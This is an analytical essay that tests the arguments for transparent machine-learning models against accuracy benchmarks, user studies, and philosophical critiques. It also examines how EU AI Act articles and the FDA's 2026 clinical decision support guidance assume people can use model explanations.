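Missing control groups can distort results more than any of this. In the first apartment-price experiment, people who had no model were wrong by $331,000 on average. The error was $98,000 smaller, at $233,000, for people who saw the two-feature formula, and $99,000 smaller for people who used the same model with its formula hidden. Without that last group, a team could have credited the improvement to transparency.

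## The arguments for interpretable models, tested against the evidence

Null results in user studies contradict only part of the case for transparent models. The best-known version of that case, which Rudin has made since 2018, has five premises.

| Premise | Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | On tabular data, a transparent model can predict about as well as a black box | Compare models on the same data |
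| Faithfulness | The model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misdescribe it | No test needed, since it is true by definition |
| Understanding | People can follow the calculation | Ask people to predict the model's output |
| Decisions | People who understand a model use it better | Show the same model open and hidden |
| Checking | Auditors and affected people can find faults and wrong inputs | Plant faults and see who finds them |

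Experiments in which people use a finished model provide evidence about understanding and decisions, but not about accuracy or faithfulness. They provide only weak evidence about checking, because people check models with more time and for a different purpose.

If a transparent model is as accurate as a black box, choosing it has little downside. Studies that find no improvement in people's decisions remove one reason to choose it, but they give no reason to prefer the black box. Even the harm in the apartment-price experiments is only a reason not to show users the model's weights. A hospital could still publish a points score, let its specialists inspect it and show the doctor on the ward only the result. The case for transparent models therefore depends heavily on whether they are as accurate as black boxes.

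### How much accuracy transparent models give up

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) bases the accuracy premise on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many very different models often predict the same data about equally well.

Rudin limits the argument to noisy outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays, which depends partly on events that aren't in the data. A complex model will fit some of the accidents in old cases and do worse on new ones. The analyst notices this in testing and turns to simpler models. Many of these perform about equally well, so some are likely to be short enough to read. Complex neural networks have a clear advantage on problems where the answer doesn't depend on chance, such as whether a photograph contains a chair.

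The argument also assumes that simple models can be nearly as accurate as complex ones, but whether they are depends on the data. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of several features, though they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small.

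*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven kinds of model on loan data from FICO, a US credit-scoring company. Each score measures how well a model ranked borrowers by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A transparent additive model scored 0.806. The best black box, a support vector machine, scored 0.799, and an eight-layer neural network scored 0.792. Scores varied by about 0.02 between test samples, so the order means little, but no black box scored higher than the additive model. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain black boxes, and the organisers thought no accurate transparent model existed.

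In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) found that two interpretable models ranked cases slightly less accurately than black boxes. On eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, they measured the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Four kinds of black box averaged 0.917, an additive model with one curve per feature scored 0.900, and a linear model scored 0.883. In 1,000 such pairs, the black boxes would put about 17 more in the right order than the additive model.

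That gap could understate or overstate how much performance is lost by using a transparent model. An organisation would use the best of the four black boxes, which probably scored higher than their average. But the additive model had no charts for pairs of features, which might have recovered part of the difference. The eight datasets also include spam and speech sounds, where chance matters less than in lending or medicine, so they aren't an ideal test of a claim about noisy outcomes.

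Selbæk and Hammer think their results favour keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards. A predictor rebuilt from SHAP explanations alone scored 0.895, almost as high as the additive model. But a computer did the rebuilding, so the score doesn't show that people can understand the explanations. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an explanation can be informative without being comprehensible, and that accuracy figures can't settle whether people can audit or contest a decision.

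Interpretable models lose more performance when they have to be extremely short. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) limits the model to one sentence that a shop assistant could say to a customer. It uses data from a 2003 experiment in which a retailer mailed a $10 discount to randomly chosen households. Targeting customers with the best three-condition sentence earned 23 cents (7.5%) less per customer than targeting them with the best black box. It still earned 38 cents more per customer than mailing everyone, which is about 60% of the black box's gain over mailing everyone.

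This is a poor estimate of what is lost by using an additive model or a decision tree, which can hold far more than one sentence. Zhang's work also supports part of Rudin's argument, because finding the best sentence directly from the data was more profitable than building a black box first and then simplifying it.

The argument works only if the same model is both accurate and understandable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, doubts that this is true of the more accurate kind of additive model, which includes charts for pairs of features. Koike argues that in practice these charts are too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. BAM restricts each chart to a simple bump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and came close to those with them. The doctors in Hegselmann's study read charts of pairs about as well as single curves,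 so Koike's verdict may be a little harsh, but they saw only a few of their model's charts.

If one transparent model performs poorly, another may still do well. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 transparent methods on 216 datasets. When the output was a category, no method was consistently best and the usual measures of a dataset's complexity didn't help in choosing one, so an organisation may have to try several. Methods designed to produce very short models took much longer to fit.

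### What Rudin and colleagues say about users

Rudin and her co-authors have written much less about whether people make better decisions with these models. In their long 2021 review of the field, they leave questions of human-computer interaction for later. They define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints chosen to make it easier for people in a given field to understand.

This definition is flexible enough to cover both a doctor's points score and an engineer's set of curves. It also makes the understanding premise hard to refute. If people fail to understand a model, defenders of the premise can say that the designer chose the wrong constraints. Researchers can test the premise only if they specify the constraints in advance.

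Rudin offers one such constraint, that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two. The first apartment-price experiment doesn't fit this limit well. Eight weights are within that range, but people who saw them predicted the model's output less accurately than people who didn't.

Rudin's own work offers a stronger reply. From 2007, her team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records from the nineteenth century. On the original data, all the algorithms performed within 1% of one another. But power engineers could read a logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and redefine the problem. Rudin says these changes made the predictions more accurate.

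If that is typical, the main benefit of transparency comes before anyone uses the model. An experiment can't detect this benefit if it gives everyone the same finished model, built on data that has already been corrected. But the evidence from the New York project is one team's account, with no comparison group. Engineers who saw only a list of a black box's worst predictions might have found some of the same problems.

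Rudin and colleagues also suggest letting experts who dislike a model choose another. Their algorithms can find all the small decision trees that are nearly as accurate as the best one. For the data that journalists used to study COMPAS, one search found 1,365 such trees, and an interactive tool lets people browse them. An expert can look for a tree without an implausible rule and choose it without losing much accuracy, which isn't guaranteed when editing a curve by hand.

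But someone still has to decide which rules are implausible, and the doctors in Hegselmann's study agreed on which charts to keep no more than would be expected by chance. With 1,365 trees to choose from, each doctor has a good chance of finding one that fits what they already believe. The method also selects trees that fit the old data, so a tree can still be unsafe if those data are misleading, as they were about asthma and pneumonia.

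*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a direct reply to the user studies. Rudin co-wrote it with Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, who worked on the apartment-price experiments, and others. It calls on researchers to test whether explanations help people do a specific task better, instead of asking whether people find them plausible or satisfying.

They also had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. Only 11% included a user study. About half were mainly about models designed to be interpretable, so the shortage of user studies extends beyond work on post-hoc methods. These figures are approximate, because the language model agreed with the researchers on 22 of 25 sampled answers.

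Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize post-hoc explanations and still prefer transparent models where feasible. But it would be reasonable to apply the same test to a points score. By that standard, a short model has not yet been shown to improve its users' decisions, however faithful it is.

### Trusting tests instead of formulas

Some philosophers think people ask too much of explanations. Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that we want to understand a model for the sake of something else, such as knowing that its output is reliable or that it doesn't discriminate. If we can establish those things directly, by measuring its errors overall and for each group, we may not need to understand the model.

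*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) makes a similar case from the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and many treatments with a convincing explanation turned out to be useless or harmful. London thinks careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation when knowledge of causes is so incomplete.

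Rudin answers that test results can make a model look better than it is. She cites a neural network that used the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine, not the disease. Such a network may do well at the hospital that supplied the images but badly at another. Rudin and colleagues also describe a model for fertility treatment whose test score was too high because the sample contained many obvious cases.

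The pneumonia model's asthma rule is harder for London's argument to handle, because the model predicted past deaths well but would have been dangerous for deciding whom to admit. London could reply that the hospital should test the new admission policy as well as the predictions. A trial might well reveal the danger, but only after doctors had sent some asthmatic patients home, whereas one reader with medical training could see the problem in the rule beforehand. Readers also miss problems, however, as the original researchers did when they overlooked two similar patterns in the same data.

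A hospital can both read a model and test it. The disagreement is about what to do when a black box performs better in a good test. London would generally accept the black box. Rudin says she has not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that required one, so for her the choice rarely arises. A performance gap like the one Selbæk and Hammer found would force the choice, and the answer would then depend on how much harm the interpretable model's extra errors do.

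Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, warn that explanations can falsely reassure doctors about individual patients. For example, a highlighted patch on a scan shows which area influenced the model's output, and the doctor assumes it did so for a sensible reason. They mainly object to post-hoc explanations, which Rudin also rejects, but they recommend thorough validation, while she recommends interpretable models.

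A transparent model removes one source of false reassurance, because its explanation can't be wrong about the model. People can still mistake a weight the model actually uses for a fact about the world, as some may have done with the apartment formula's price per bathroom.

Green (2022) goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which reviews 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. In his view, the policies can even do harm, because they let an agency adopt a flawed tool and then blame its front-line staff for the errors. He would require agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and to submit this evidence to public review.

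Dane County is a partial exception to his pessimism, since the judge there made fewer mistakes than following the score automatically would have produced. But the judge did about equally well without the score. The judge's ability to ignore bad scores therefore doesn't show that the score was useful, and the county might have done just as well without it. Green's proposal fits this evidence well, because it would require an agency to find out whether a tool improves decisions before adopting it.

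### Reasons that don't depend on better decisions

Some arguments for transparency would survive even if no judge or doctor ever made a better decision because of it.

Rudin argues against complicated models on the grounds that they are more likely to be given wrong inputs. Suppose staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, and the mistakes are independent. With the 130 or so answers that COMPAS requires, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. With the nine factors of the Public Safety Assessment, it is 9%. The lower risk comes from having few inputs, so a black box with nine inputs would have it too. But a readable model also lets the person affected work out whether a mistake changed the result.

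That makes it easier to contest a decision. A defendant's lawyer only needs to reproduce the score, and she has far more time to do so than participants had for each case in the experiments.

Audits for discrimination depend less on transparency than they may seem to. A formula shows whether a lender uses race, but not whether the lender wrongly rejects more applicants from one group, because features such as postcode can stand in for race. To find that out, an auditor needs each group's decisions and outcomes, which she can also use to audit a black box. Krishnan is right to that extent. If the auditor finds a disparity, the formula can help her identify which feature causes it.

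Outside auditors also need access to the model. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality predictions from BreezoMeter that rated the air as good while people found ash on their cars. The model was proprietary, and Rudin doubts that outsiders will ever learn what went wrong. Publishing the model would have mattered more in this case than making it simple. Companies have little reason to publish simple models, since nobody pays for each use of a very short formula. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum instead.

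People may also deserve a reason for decisions that affect them. Zhang imagines two customers at a checkout, one of whom gets 20% off. The shop assistant can't just tell the other that excluding her was more profitable. If the shop's rule is "customers who haven't bought anything in the last thirty days and live in Chicago", the assistant can state it in full. People who are refused a loan or sent to prison deserve at least as full an explanation. This argument is based on respect for the person, so an experiment on the accuracy of lending decisions can't refute it.

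Such a reason explains the model's decision, but not necessarily why people fail to repay. In the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues measured how much each model relied on each feature by scrambling that feature and seeing how much worse the predictions became. Scrambling the share of their credit limits that applicants had used raised the penalty for poor predictions by 23% in the logistic regression and not at all in the additive model, although the two were about equally accurate. If the logistic regression rejects an applicant for heavy card use, that is the true reason for the decision, but another lender with an equally good model might have given a different reason or approved the loan.

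### Rules that assume people can use what they see

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger would ban a black box wherever a transparent model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same problem. Neither rule depends on users making better decisions when they can read a model. The stronger rule would need a definition of "equally well", since scores of 0.917 and 0.900 might count as equal for a shop but not for a cancer clinic. The weaker rule avoids this problem because it only requires people to report both numbers.

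Existing laws rely more on the user. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has three relevant articles on high-risk systems, a category that includes credit scoring and recruitment:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people who oversee the system understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it.
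- Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and of the decision's main elements.

As of October 2026, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, in a section on remedies, but it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so it is unclear how much people can do with it before December 2027.

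None of the three articles requires a transparent model. The user studies cast the most doubt on Article 14, because it lists almost exactly the abilities that people in the experiments lacked. Overseers who are aware of over-reliance may also fail to avoid it. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a developer could provide every recommended display even if the clerk using them still missed most errors. Under Green's proposal, evidence of performance would fill this gap.

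Article 86 makes a more modest assumption. It serves the person who receives the decision, who benefits from a true account even if the decision stays the same. But the article may not require a true account. Rudin raised this objection to the GDPR, the EU's older data-protection law, which in her reading leaves open whether an explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Article 86 requires an account of the main elements of a decision, which a company might try to supply with a post-hoc explanation.

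Zhang reads the GDPR more strictly, as requiring firms to explain their algorithms fully. Zhang calculates that a retailer with 10 million customers would lose 23 cents per customer, or $2.3 million, a month by switching to the one-sentence rule. If the fine is about $20 million and the chance of receiving it is 10%, the expected fine is $2 million, so the retailer might prefer to break the law. The 10% is an assumption, but the example shows why the loss of accuracy matters to regulators as well as developers.

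In the United States, transparency can help exempt software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that a 2016 law excludes software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. One criterion rules out software that analyses medical images, so many of the tools that can still qualify work with tabular data. Another, reprinted in Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, requires that the software be intended to let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that clinicians don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

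The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued revised guidance on these criteria on January 6, 2026, and replaced it on January 29, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Frier Levitt, a law firm, reports that the FDA recommends that software makers satisfy the criterion on independent review by stating the software's intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs, and, in plain language, how they developed and validated the algorithm.

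That list includes the inputs but not the weights. It may still give clinicians much of what they need, since in sales-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people made smaller errors once they knew which features a black box used. A doctor who knows that a score ignores kidney function can allow for it. But she can't tell from the list whether the score gives age too much weight, the sort of error that medical knowledge would help her find.

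Weak evidence about users matters most for the exemption, because the clinician's own review replaces a regulator's. In the antidepressant study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians chose worse drugs when the advice was wrong, and explanations did not reliably prevent this. No comparable study has given clinicians a model with known errors and compared their decisions when its workings were visible with those when they were hidden. The legal test also concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so a developer can meet it without measuring how many wrong recommendations they catch.

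Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that, under the FDA's January revision, software for time-critical decisions may fail the criterion because the clinician has no time for an independent review. National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how automated the software is. The concern about time fits the experiments in which people stayed accurate on more complicated rules only by taking longer. But the FDA has not defined which decisions are time-critical, and a doctor with thirty patients to see may have no more time for a routine prescription than for an emergency.
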